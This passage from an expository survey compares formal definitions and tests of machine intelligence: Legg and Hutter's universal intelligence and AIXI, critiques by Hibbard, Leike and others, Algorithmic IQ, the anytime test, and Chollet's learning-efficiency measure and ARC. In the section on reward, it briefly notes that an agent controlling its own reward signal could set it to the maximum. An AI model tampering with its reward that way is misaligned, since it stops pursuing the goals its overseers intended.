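This cap makes the measure reward quick learning, although the formula has no explicit term for learning. Suppose an environment pays 1/2 for a correct first move, 1/4 for a correct second move, 1/8 for the third, and so on. An agent that learns after one mistake earns 1/2 in total, while one that needs three mistakes earns only 1/8. Other environments give most of their reward later, and there a slow but thorough learner does better. Legg and Hutter therefore still rely on a choice of time horizon, but they have moved it into the environments, where it is harder to see.

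Legg and Hutter then include every environment whose behaviour a program can compute. These environments can involve chance, such as coin tosses, as long as a program can compute the odds. Critics sometimes object that the real universe might not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics is incomputable, and that even if one were found, an agent that did well in all computable environments would probably still do well in ours.

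The list of environments is infinite, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter weight them by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits will print them. An environment of complexity K has a weight of 2 to the power −K, so each extra bit halves it. The full measure is

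Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over every environment μ, and Υ (capital upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. The weights add up to no more than 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

### Why simple environments count more

Legg and Hutter base the weighting on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. The correct answer on an IQ test is 10, so people who prefer simple explanations already score higher on these tests. If simple environments carry most of the weight, agents with the same preference will do well on average.

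Intelligent agents won't do well every time. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says yes wins the note, until round 13, when the man shoots anyone who says yes. A player who has noticed the pattern will say yes and die, while a less intelligent player who missed it may say no and survive. The first player still made the more intelligent choice, which is why the measure averages over many environments.

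*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that the razor favors short answers, whereas the programs here are questions, and longer programs are harder questions. One could reply that the program is also an answer for the agent, which is trying to work out which environment it is in. Even so, the argument is partly circular. Agents that prefer simple hypotheses do well on this measure because Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight. How well that preference works outside the measure depends on how simple the world is.

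### From random moves to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check the formula by ranking some agents in theory. An agent that acts at random scores very low. So does Deep Blue, because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns anywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue. A learner whose table covers the last two steps scores higher still, because it can discover, for example, that alternating between two actions earns reward. An agent that also looks two rewards ahead ranks above all of these, because it will climb a playground slide, which earns nothing, to get the ride down.

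A short program that keeps a table therefore ranks above Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov. Legg and Hutter intend this result because they want to measure generality. They also suggest that a person's universal intelligence may not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

At the top of the scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. It works like this:

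- AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, weighted by 2^(−K).
- After each observation it discards hypotheses that the evidence rules out and shifts weight towards those that predicted the observation well.
- It considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all the remaining hypotheses.

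No agent can beat AIXI's score on the same reference machine, because AIXI maximises the sum that defines the score. No computer can run it, because K is incomputable, and AIXI's planning would be infeasible even if K were computable. AIXI still serves as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, places universal AI at the end of a continuum that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence.

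### A small example

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Agent P achieves the maximum value of 1.0 in the simplest environment and 0.2 in each of the others. Agent Q achieves 0.6 in the simplest and 0.9 in each of the others.

P: 1.0/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.281

Q: 0.6/4 + 0.9/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.291

Q is slightly ahead. Measuring the same two agents with a different reference machine gives complexities of 1, 4 and 5 bits and weights of 1/2, 1/16 and 1/32.

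P: 1.0/2 + 0.2/16 + 0.2/32 = 0.519

Q: 0.6/2 + 0.9/16 + 0.9/32 = 0.384

P is now well ahead, although neither agent has changed. Real programming languages differ in the same way. Legg and Veness observe that Lisp, which is designed around lists, would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, while a language like Prolog would favour those that are easy to describe with logical rules.

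### The choice of reference machine

By a well-known theorem, switching reference machines changes the complexity of any object by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This bound offers little protection here because K is an exponent in the formula. A difference of 10 bits hardly matters for the complexity of a long object, but it changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. In the example above, changes of one bit were enough to reverse the ranking.

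Hibbard proves that the damage can be arbitrarily bad. For any environment, one can design a machine that runs it when given the one-bit program "1" and requires every other program to start with a long string of zeros. That environment then has half of all the possible weight, and with just over ten zeros, all the others together have less than a thousandth. If the environment is chess, Deep Blue counts as one of the most intelligent agents possible.

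Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, apply the same kind of trick to AIXI. They construct a prior, the set of weights an agent starts with, that makes AIXI nearly certain that any departure from a fixed routine leads to "hell", where the reward is zero forever. As long as the routine yields a little reward, AIXI sticks to it and never finds out that this hell doesn't exist. If the routine predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does worse than tossing a coin, which would get half the bits right.

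An AIXI with a prior like this can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured on an ordinary reference machine. Conversely, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective", and Hutter was one of its inventors.

Even if nobody would choose such contrived machines, they are hard to rule out because researchers have no agreed way to identify a "natural" machine. Legg and Hutter suggested allowing only simple machines, and they expected the choice among those to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Markus Müller tried to derive a natural machine from how briefly different machines can simulate one another, but Leike and Hutter report that the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine would still leave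 researchers to choose the standard, and it might not exclude the bad machines. If AIXI abandons its routine only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the machine that causes this behavior needs at most 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Researchers once conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a bad prior can prevent this, and that adding exploration helps. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable it seems, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter describe another exploring agent that eventually does well, on average over time, whatever the reference machine, but to do so it has to try actions that it knows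 are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

Exploration improves the agent but doesn't change the measure, so P and Q would still swap places. A universal intelligence score is meaningful only when the reference machine is stated, much as an average accuracy is only for a stated number of steps.

### Why the weights can't be equal

If a finite version of the measure weighted all environments equally, every agent would get the same score, according to the No Free Lunch theorem. Some critics have used this theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply to their measure, because their weights are unequal.

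Hibbard shows how much depends on that reply. He replaces the infinite list of environments with finite machines, gives equal weight to all machines of the same size, and allows only machines that never return to an earlier state. He then proves that every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. To illustrate why, if pressing the left-hand button has brought a reward ten times in a row, then for every environment in which the eleventh press is rewarded, there is another that was identical up to that point in which it isn't. Both count equally, so the agent's experience doesn't help it choose what to do next.

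Hibbard points out that the physical universe obeys the rule against repeated states, because of the second law of thermodynamics. People can still predict what will happen because new situations resemble old ones. A useful measure therefore has to favour environments in which agents can use the past to predict the future. Weighting by simplicity does this, but it also means that the measure can separate good agents from bad ones only because of the weights, which depend on the reference machine.

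Hibbard prefers to write the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, since much of the physical world is numerical and similar actions there tend to have similar effects. He also proposes a minimum program length, so that a few tiny environments can't dominate the measure. These changes make the measure somewhat less universal, but its environments are more like the ones we live in.

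### Too much credit for easy problems

Even with a sensible reference machine, most of the weight goes to very simple environments. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) estimate that the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of it. Many of these can't distinguish between agents, such as one that gives the same reward whatever the agent does. An agent that solved every problem below 20 bits and none above would score better than a brilliant agent that was careless with simple problems. They also argue that programs which give most of their reward later are generally longer, so the measure favours agents that prioritise early rewards.

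Hibbard, in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, makes the same complaint about easy environments. He also objects that the formula counts rewards from the first step, whereas we normally let people learn before we judge them. In his 2008 paper he is more sympathetic to counting early rewards, since it also gives credit for learning quickly. He thinks luck is a worse problem, because a few fortunate moves at the start of a simple environment can be worth more than excellent play in a hard one.

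Hibbard's alternative is a game like matching pennies. The agent tries to predict an opponent's next binary digit, and the opponent tries to be unpredictable. The agent passes if it eventually stops making mistakes. Opponents are finite machines, and level m contains every opponent with at most m internal states. An opponent with a single state can only output a constant digit, copy the agent's last digit or reverse it. The agent's intelligence is the highest m at which it learns to predict every opponent. Hibbard also records t, the number of steps the agent takes to master them all. Of two agents at the same level, the one with the lower t is more intelligent.

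This rewards success against hard opponents, as Hibbard intended, and allows time to learn. The scale also has no ceiling. Every finite agent has a finite level, and for every level there is an agent that reaches it. But the agent in Hibbard's proof lists all the opponents up to size m, simulates each one, and follows the first on the list that hasn't yet been wrong. It reaches a high level by using large amounts of memory and computation, which most people wouldn't consider intelligence. The pass rule is also harsh, because one unsolved opponent at level 5 keeps an agent below that level even if it can predict thousands of larger ones.

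Legg and Hutter's measure can't avoid the problem by reweighting. As Hibbard acknowledges, if infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, the weights must shrink towards zero as complexity rises. A designer can change only how fast they shrink and where the list of environments begins.

### Computation, knowledge and reward

Nobody can calculate a universal intelligence score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a fault in a definition, and they compare their definition to that of randomness. Mathematicians define an infinite sequence as random if it has no regularity that could be used to compress it. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians run many tests instead. If we defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could design a regular sequence that passed them all. The comparison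 is fair, but it helps only if approximate tests of intelligence exist and agree with one another.

The formula also doesn't penalize an agent for using more computation, and Legg and Hutter think it shouldn't. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that ignoring computation makes intelligence look easier to build than it is, since a designer could rely on exhaustive search.

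The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a version called "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", which adjusts for the computing resources an agent uses. This can easily change a ranking. If Q in the example above used ten times as much computation as P, dividing each score by computation would put P far ahead on both reference machines. Hibbard finds the idea interesting but sees a use for a measure of success regardless of the resources used. Both measures seem useful. Legg and Hutter call intelligence per unit of computation a key goal for engineers but deny that it should define intelligence. The adjustment also requires a unit for measuring computation, which raises the choice of clock again.

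The philosopher Ned Block raised a related objection by imagining a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter accept that a big enough table could have high universal intelligence, and they don't consider this a problem because it would still solve a huge range of problems. Leike and Hutter prove a version of this for the case where later rewards count for less and less. A program can then come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's moves for enough initial steps and doing anything after that.

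Agents that learn quickly score well on universal intelligence, but agents that already knew what to do score at least as well. The measure deducts nothing for prior knowledge, which is one of Chollet's objections to it. It therefore measures skill rather than learning speed, though learning usually improves an agent's score because no practical agent could prepare for so many environments.

Reducing every goal to a reward is also questionable. Legg and Hutter needed a way to tell an agent what to aim for. Using language would exclude dogs and most machines, and a built-in goal would restrict each agent to one task. A reward signal works for all these agents, as treats do in animal training. But in people the signal is internal, as when a burn hurts, and an agent that controlled its own reward could set it to the maximum, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs. They concede that a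 more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, but they leave it out for simplicity. Chen's objection that people and machines may pursue different goals also remains unanswered.

### Algorithmic IQ

Legg and Veness turned the formula into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, by sampling environments at random. They generate the program for each environment bit by bit, so the chance of producing any particular program halves with each extra bit. Short programs therefore come up more often, which applies the formula's weighting without calculating K. The agent's score is its average reward over the sample.

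The environments are programs written in BF, a language with eight basic symbols, plus an added instruction for random values. Rewards run from −100 to 100. The test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 computing steps in one cycle, because no general method can tell whether a slow program will ever finish. The first bit of each program determines whether the signs of all its rewards are reversed, so an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

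They compared six agents, mostly on 10,000 sampled programs each. In runs of 100,000 steps the scores came out in the order they expected:

1. Random, which scored zero
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations
3. Q(0), a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each situation
4. Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier actions
5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate
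6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI

In shorter runs, all the learning agents scored lower. The first five kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead because its elaborate world model took longer to learn. The learning curves cross again, so which agent is most intelligent depends on the length of the run. MC-AIXI also scored higher when it planned more, but using a longer history seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight.

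The ranking stayed the same despite changes to the number of symbols, the order of the outputs and the computing limit, which is mildly reassuring about the reference machine. But these were all small variations on BF, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that a single language is only one data point. They chose agents whose order they could guess in advance, so the result shows that the test ranks simple learning programs sensibly, but not how it would rank a person, or a language model against a chess program.

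### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would work for any subject, whether a child, a chimpanzee or a program, and would give a score whenever the tester stopped it. They replace K with a computable complexity, which adds the length of the environment's program to the logarithm of its longest response time. This excludes environments that take hours to respond. They also exclude dead ends by requiring that the subject's actions can always affect its reward. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and each environment must be balanced so that acting at random earns zero in the long run.

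One sample environment is a 9 by 9 grid where two objects called Good and Evil move along repeating paths. The subject gets more reward the closer it is to Good and the further it is from Evil, so it does best by working out Good's path and following it.

The test adapts both difficulty and speed. It begins with a complexity of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond. After each environment it updates them:

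new complexity = old complexity × (1 + average reward / 2)

new time limit = old time limit × 1.5

Success leads to harder environments and failure to easier ones, while the time limit always grows. No environment appears twice, and the final score is the average reward over all of them. A subject might fail on purpose to get back to easier environments, but the drop in difficulty is proportional to the negative reward, so it would have to lose many points to get a big drop.

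The 2010 paper reports no measurements. It predicts that a person would score zero if the test stopped after a few microseconds and more than zero after several minutes, but it leaves open how long a reliable assessment of a human would take.

The update rule suggests the test could be very long. The 36th environment is the first to last a full second. The 35 before it take only about three seconds together, but someone who needs a second to act would score zero in all of them. The test gets through about 52 environments in an hour, so perfect scores in the other 17 would give this person an average of only about 0.33, a handicap that a fast program doesn't have. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe do let testers start with a longer time limit if they know something about the subject. They also describe a version that counts steps instead of time, and suggest giving both versions to distinguish slow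 subjects from unintelligent ones.

### Trials on people

People have taken some simpler, related tests. In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo developed the C-test, in which people give the next letter in a series, and each series is rated by a computable form of complexity. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the answer is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and the answer is g. People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on a conventional IQ test.

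In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe gave ordinary IQ tests to some simple programs. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) recounts that the programs scored about as well as people. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this as confirmation that the C-test, which has a similar format, couldn't be a universal test either. Legg and Veness add that a letter series doesn't let subjects explore, because their answers don't affect what comes next.

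In 2011, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested people and programs in interactive environments. Each environment had three, six or nine states, and the rewarding and punishing states changed along a fixed random path. According to Legg and Veness, people did no better than simple Q-learning, the kind of algorithm that came third from bottom in the Algorithmic IQ ranking.

Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns like these suit algorithms better than people. That is plausible, and it would make the trial a poor guide to human intelligence in general. But it would also be a problem for universal intelligence, because the formula gives most of its weight to small abstract environments that have little to do with anything people are good at. Either people are only slightly more intelligent than a table of numbers, or the measure includes every computable environment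 but gives too much weight to the wrong ones.

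## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills

Under universal intelligence, an agent's success counts the same whether it learned what to do or knew from the start. François Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence has to distinguish the two. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs tests based on his theory, more briefly defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans".

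### How developers buy skill

Researchers once expected a machine to need intelligence to play chess, and many changed their minds when a machine won. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) describes the same reaction to programs that played Go, recognised images or translated texts. Critics said the program had only tried a huge number of possibilities, or the intelligence belonged to its programmers.

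Chollet thinks this keeps happening because people use "intelligence" in two senses. Minsky meant a collection of skills at particular tasks, while Alan Turing and John McCarthy meant the ability to acquire new skills. A person has to learn to play chess well, but developers can give a machine the same skill by writing the knowledge into the program or by supplying so many examples that the system rarely encounters anything unlike them. Chollet argues that, with enough data, even a lookup table that returns the response to the most similar past situation could reach any level of skill.

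One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. It could handle only a small share of the game's characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

ARC Prize writes that unlimited knowledge or data lets developers "buy" skill. A score on a known task therefore reflects both what the developers put in and how well the system learns. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads. On this view, a system can have many skills but little ability to acquire new ones.

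Skill that comes from built-in knowledge or extensive training is still useful. Pfister and Jud note that it can replace intelligence wherever people know the conditions in advance. If programmers have planned for every shelf and box in a warehouse, their robot needs intelligence only when something changes, such as the position of the shelves. Legg and Hutter made a related distinction earlier, in *Universal Intelligence*, writing that solving a difficult problem immediately is "a matter of experience, rather than intelligence".

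### Levels of generalization

Generalization is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet ranks systems by how large a difference they can cope with:

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only situations its designers worked out completely | A noughts-and-crosses program that stores every position |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
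| Broad | Unforeseen situations across many related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that resemble earlier ones only in abstract ways | A person who takes up an unfamiliar trade |

In 2019 he thought that only living things had reached the extreme level.

A task can be new to a system without being new to the people who built it. For example, the program that researchers wrote to solve IQ-test problems may be given a new number series, but its programmers may have already studied hundreds of series and written a rule for each type. If we treat the programmers as part of the system, the series isn't new, because they had already done the generalizing. Chollet calls success at tasks that neither the system nor its developers had encountered "developer-aware generalization", and he thinks tests of intelligence should require it. Testers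 therefore have to keep their tasks secret from developers as well as from machines.

### The four quantities

Chollet's full definition uses four quantities. To define them, he imagines a training phase in which a system practises a task and gets feedback, followed by an evaluation on further situations. He calls the sequence of practice a "curriculum". The "solution" is the shortest program that performs the task well enough in the evaluation, and its length in bits is its Kolmogorov complexity, written H.

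- The scope is the set of tasks over which the tester wants to judge the system.
- Priors (P) are the share of the solution that the system already has before training. Only relevant information counts, so a system that is learning to sort parcels loses nothing for knowing the capital of Peru.
- Experience (E) is the relevant information that the system receives in training and didn't already have, as a proportion of the solution's length. A repeated lesson counts again only if the system failed to absorb it the first time.
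- Generalization difficulty (GD) is the share of the solution that is missing from the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

As a formula, the last of these is

GD = H(solution | best training program) / H(solution)

where the vertical bar means "given". The top line is the number of extra bits someone would need to write the solution if they already had the best training program. Suppose a learner driver practises only on dry roads and takes the test in snow. The simplest way to drive perfectly in practice leaves out everything about snow, so GD is high. If the test takes place on the same dry roads, GD is close to zero.

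### The formula

With fewer subscripts than Chollet uses, the intelligence of a system is

I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

The average covers every task in the scope. The weight ω (omega) is how much the tester values skill at the task, and it also puts tasks with different scoring systems on one scale. The threshold θ (theta) is the level of skill the task requires. The sum Σ covers every curriculum C that brings the system to that threshold, and Pr(C) is the probability that the system gets C. P depends on the system and the task, while E and GD also depend on the curriculum.

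Without the weights and probabilities, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems, X and Y, learn to sort parcels by practising on the same ones. Both reach a skill of 0.9, the weight is 1, and each has only one possible curriculum. The solution is 1,000 bits long, and the best training program lacks 400 of those bits, so GD is 0.4.

X starts with 400 relevant bits and learns the other 600 in one pass through the parcels, so its P is 0.4 and its E is 0.6. Y starts with 500 relevant bits but forgets some of what it learns. It goes through the parcels several times and receives 1,500 relevant bits before it retains the remaining 500, so its P is 0.5 and its E is 1.5.

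X: 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.36

Y: 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.18

The courier would find the two equally good at sorting parcels, but X is twice as intelligent by this measure. If the test had used only parcels that the best training program could already sort, GD would have been zero and so would both scores, because the measure gives no credit for skill at tasks that require no generalization.

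The formula leaves out computation, time, energy and risk, which Chollet lists as factors a tester could add. Without them, a system that finds the answer by checking a billion possibilities can score as well as one that finds it immediately, provided both used the same information.

### Why the scope is human

A tester has to choose which tasks are in scope, and Chollet would choose tasks that people can learn. He wants researchers to aim for "a specifically human-like form of intelligence" (quoted in Chen) and to measure progress against people.

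He argues that human intelligence is specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, which is hard for computers to do perfectly. When researchers ask people to find the longest route instead, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. The two problems look almost the same mathematically, but only finding a short route resembles anything our ancestors had to do.

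Chollet's main criticism of universal intelligence is that it measures minds across all possible environments. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well often swim and climb well too, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness. But the human body can't survive in most of the universe, and nobody would rank athletes by their average performance across all of it.

The criticism is reasonable, because Legg and Hutter also choose which environments matter, though they do so indirectly, through the reference machine, while Chollet chooses openly. But Chen calls the human scope somewhat anthropocentric, and it would be a poor way to judge Wang's alien, which might learn very quickly in surroundings where people learn nothing. The score measures how well a system learns the kinds of things people learn, which is what most disputes about AGI are about, but it doesn't cover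 every possible form of intelligence.

### Core knowledge

If people and machines are to compete fairly, they should start with the same knowledge. Chollet proposes to allow only what psychologists call core knowledge, which is the knowledge that people are born with or are disposed to acquire soon after birth. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, traces the idea to work by Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, who describe four such systems and possibly a fifth, for social partners. Chollet uses the four:

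- Objects hold together, continue to exist when out of sight, and affect one another by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small collections can be counted, compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has a basic geometry of lines, distances, symmetry, inside and outside.

A vocabulary question fails this standard because it favours people who grew up with the language and machines trained on a lot of text in it. A puzzle about a shape that moves until it hits a wall requires only knowledge that a young child already has. Conventional intelligence tests also assume a lot of knowledge, usually without listing it. This does little harm when the test-takers all went to similar schools, but a machine may have far less or far more of that knowledge than they do.

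Pfister and Jud doubt that Chollet's list of core knowledge is complete, because some of his own puzzles use the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which aren't on it. They also ask where core knowledge ends, since multiplication follows from addition, division from multiplication, and prime numbers from division. Testers can add the missing items, but the boundary is harder to draw. Core knowledge can't include everything derivable from it, because most of mathematics would then qualify. Children who can add still need years to reach prime numbers. A better boundary would be what young children can do, which testers can check.

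### Quantities nobody can compute

Chollet's formula inherits the problems of Kolmogorov complexity. Gurevich adds that no program can even approximate it to within a fixed number of bits.

Because GD is a ratio, it can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. Gurevich supposes that in one programming language the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits, so GD is 0.01. In a second language, every program needs another million bits, so GD becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1. The same task now appears to require almost the maximum generalization instead of almost none. Gurevich accepts that careful testers would choose a language with less built into it, but the score would still depend on that choice, however sensible.

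Gurevich finds the formal version unconvincing and notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it, but he doesn't think the theory needs it. That seems fair, because Chollet also draws practical guidelines for tests from his definition, and a tester can follow them without calculating H.

Other researchers have looked for quantities they can calculate. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, start with a very large set of possible rules and consider only those that fit the training data perfectly. They then ask what fraction of these also work on new cases:

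difficulty = −log(fraction of the fitting rules that also generalize)

If one rule in 1,024 generalizes, the difficulty is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The learner has to supply those bits through its own assumptions, known as its inductive bias, because the data don't determine which of the 1,024 rules to prefer.

Their estimates mostly match intuition. Recognising everyday objects in photographs is harder than recognising handwritten digits, and tasks are harder when an agent sees only part of its surroundings. They also found that learning new categories of simple images from a few examples can require much more inductive bias than classifying complex photographs with plenty of training data. This supports Chollet's view that a task can look easy and still demand a lot of generalisation.

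Boopathy and colleagues aim to capture broad trends rather than exact values, and they must decide at the start which rules to include. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) lets testers use more general sets of rules and choose one that suits the context. The result still depends on the set, much as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but testers can at least state which set they used and get a number.

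Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, replace the whole formula with a "g-index". A system reads a task in English and writes a program as a network of ready-made steps. They rate a task as harder the less it resembles the nearest tasks in the system's training set, and they penalise the use of data and computing power. They score the program by comparing its structure with that of a reference program, without running it. A correct program with an unusual structure could therefore lose marks, although they limit the available steps to make this less likely. Because every task is in English, the g-index also falls well short of Chollet's standard for prior knowledge.

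The computer scientist Leslie Valiant raised a more basic doubt, telling Gurevich that Chollet has a model but hasn't shown which real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. The obvious candidate is the difference between someone who understands a new job after a morning and someone who needs a month of instruction. Gurevich accepts that this kind of efficiency is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

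### The priors of a language model

Even if testers could calculate H, they would also need to know what a system knew before the test. They can learn this about a small program by reading its code, but nobody can list everything a model has learned from much of the internet, or say how much of it helps with a particular puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games in September 2026, but nobody can convert this score into a value of I, because P is unknown.

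It is unclear whether a model's training text counts as priors or as experience. The formula adds the two together, so the total is the same either way if the model learned everything relevant the first time. If it needed thousands of similar passages, counting them as experience gives a higher total and a lower score. A tester who treats the trained model as the starting point leaves that repetition out of the total.

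In practice, testers can design tasks for which the extra knowledge is of little use. If a puzzle is new and requires only core knowledge, a model that has read every encyclopedia should have little advantage over a person who hasn't. Testers can then compare the model and the person directly, without calculating P for either. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows this approach and describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

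How well this works depends on the tasks. A model may have practised on similar puzzles, like the agent that had already seen a thousand pairs of doors, and keeping the puzzles secret doesn't help if they resemble public ones. A model's huge stock of knowledge also makes its failure on a new puzzle more informative than its success, because we can't be sure how much that knowledge contributed to the success.

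### What evolution gave people

People are born with abilities shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, which seems like a great deal of uncounted training. If developers have to disclose what a model learned from text, perhaps comparisons with people should also account for what people inherited.

In the formula, P covers whatever relevant information a system has at the start, wherever it came from. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) reads the definition this way and counts it as an advantage, because it allows for the skills that natural selection builds into animals. A spider that spins a perfect web without practice has nearly all of the solution at birth, so the web is poor evidence of intelligence. It makes no difference how long this knowledge took to evolve. A model's training can be treated the same way, by counting what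 the model learned as priors and ignoring the trillions of words it learned from.

Chollet divides what people inherit into reflexes and senses, knowledge about the world, and strategies for learning, and he would count only the knowledge as priors in a test. The reflexes and senses are too specific to matter. The strategies for learning, he argues, are the intelligence that the test is supposed to measure, so it would be odd to deduct them.

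The exception is reasonable but hard to apply to language models. Training on text gives a model facts and probably also ways of learning, such as picking up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt. If evolution can produce learning strategies that count as intelligence, so can training. Testers would have to separate the model's learning strategies from its knowledge, and no one knows how to do that reliably.

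### Quick learners of little

Dividing by experience can produce strange rankings. Chollet has a second version of the formula that uses the highest skill each system can reach instead of a fixed threshold. Suppose a quick learner never gets beyond a skill of 0.5 but has a P + E of only 1, while a slow learner reaches 0.95 with a P + E of 3. If GD is 0.4 for both, then

Quick: 0.5 × 0.4 / 1 = 0.20

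Slow: 0.95 × 0.4 / 3 = 0.13

Only some uses of the formula are open to the objection that it favors systems that learn quickly but never become very skilled, which few people would want in a surgeon. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, such a system scores zero if no amount of practice brings it up to that level. Similarly, a system that learns one task very well and fails the other ninety-nine gets zero for each failure, which lowers its average. A tester who cares about high skill should therefore set high thresholds. How much skill is enough remains a matter of judgment, like the choice of time horizon for a learning curve.

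Two further objections from Chen seem to rest on a misreading. Chen says that the theory assumes unlimited data and computing power, and that it would rank machines far above people because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of items quickly. But the formula divides by experience, so large amounts of relevant data lower the score. Memorising also adds little to the score when GD is close to zero.

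A stronger complaint is that the theory gives no credit for ability a system already has. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical language model that answers every problem in some field correctly, and whose internal settings are then fixed so that it can no longer learn. By that paper's definition, the model is still intelligent in its field, and Chollet's efficiency is a separate dimension. Fixed settings don't rule out all learning, since a model can pick up a new rule from the text it is given. The complaint still holds, but a measure of learning efficiency was never meant to measure existing skill.

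### One kind of puzzle

Chollet's first test consists of coloured grids in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Aguilera Briones thinks the sharpest criticism of the theory is that, in practice, it may measure aptitude for this kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Its defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a machine that fails them has a real gap in its abilities. Aguilera Briones finds this reasonable. But it explains only why failure matters, and a machine that passes could still be good at little besides these puzzles.

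Pfister and Jud explain how that might happen. Every grid puzzle can be solved by combining a small, fixed set of operations, such as mirroring a shape or changing its colour, and the solver can check each combination against the examples before answering. A machine with enough computing power can therefore try combinations until one fits. Real problems often have neither a small, fixed set of operations nor a way to check answers in advance. A doctor can't try a thousand treatments on a patient before choosing one. The puzzle is also already framed as a search for a rule, whereas a manager whose staff keep resigning has to work out what kind of problem they are facing.

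They propose a broader definition, under which an agent is more intelligent if it achieves more diverse goals in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. This avoids tying intelligence to grids, but they don't specify how to measure diversity or weigh it against efficiency. Chollet's definition isn't tied to grids either, since its scope can contain any tasks a tester chooses. The objection applies to the test and to anyone who treats its scores as measuring the whole human scope.

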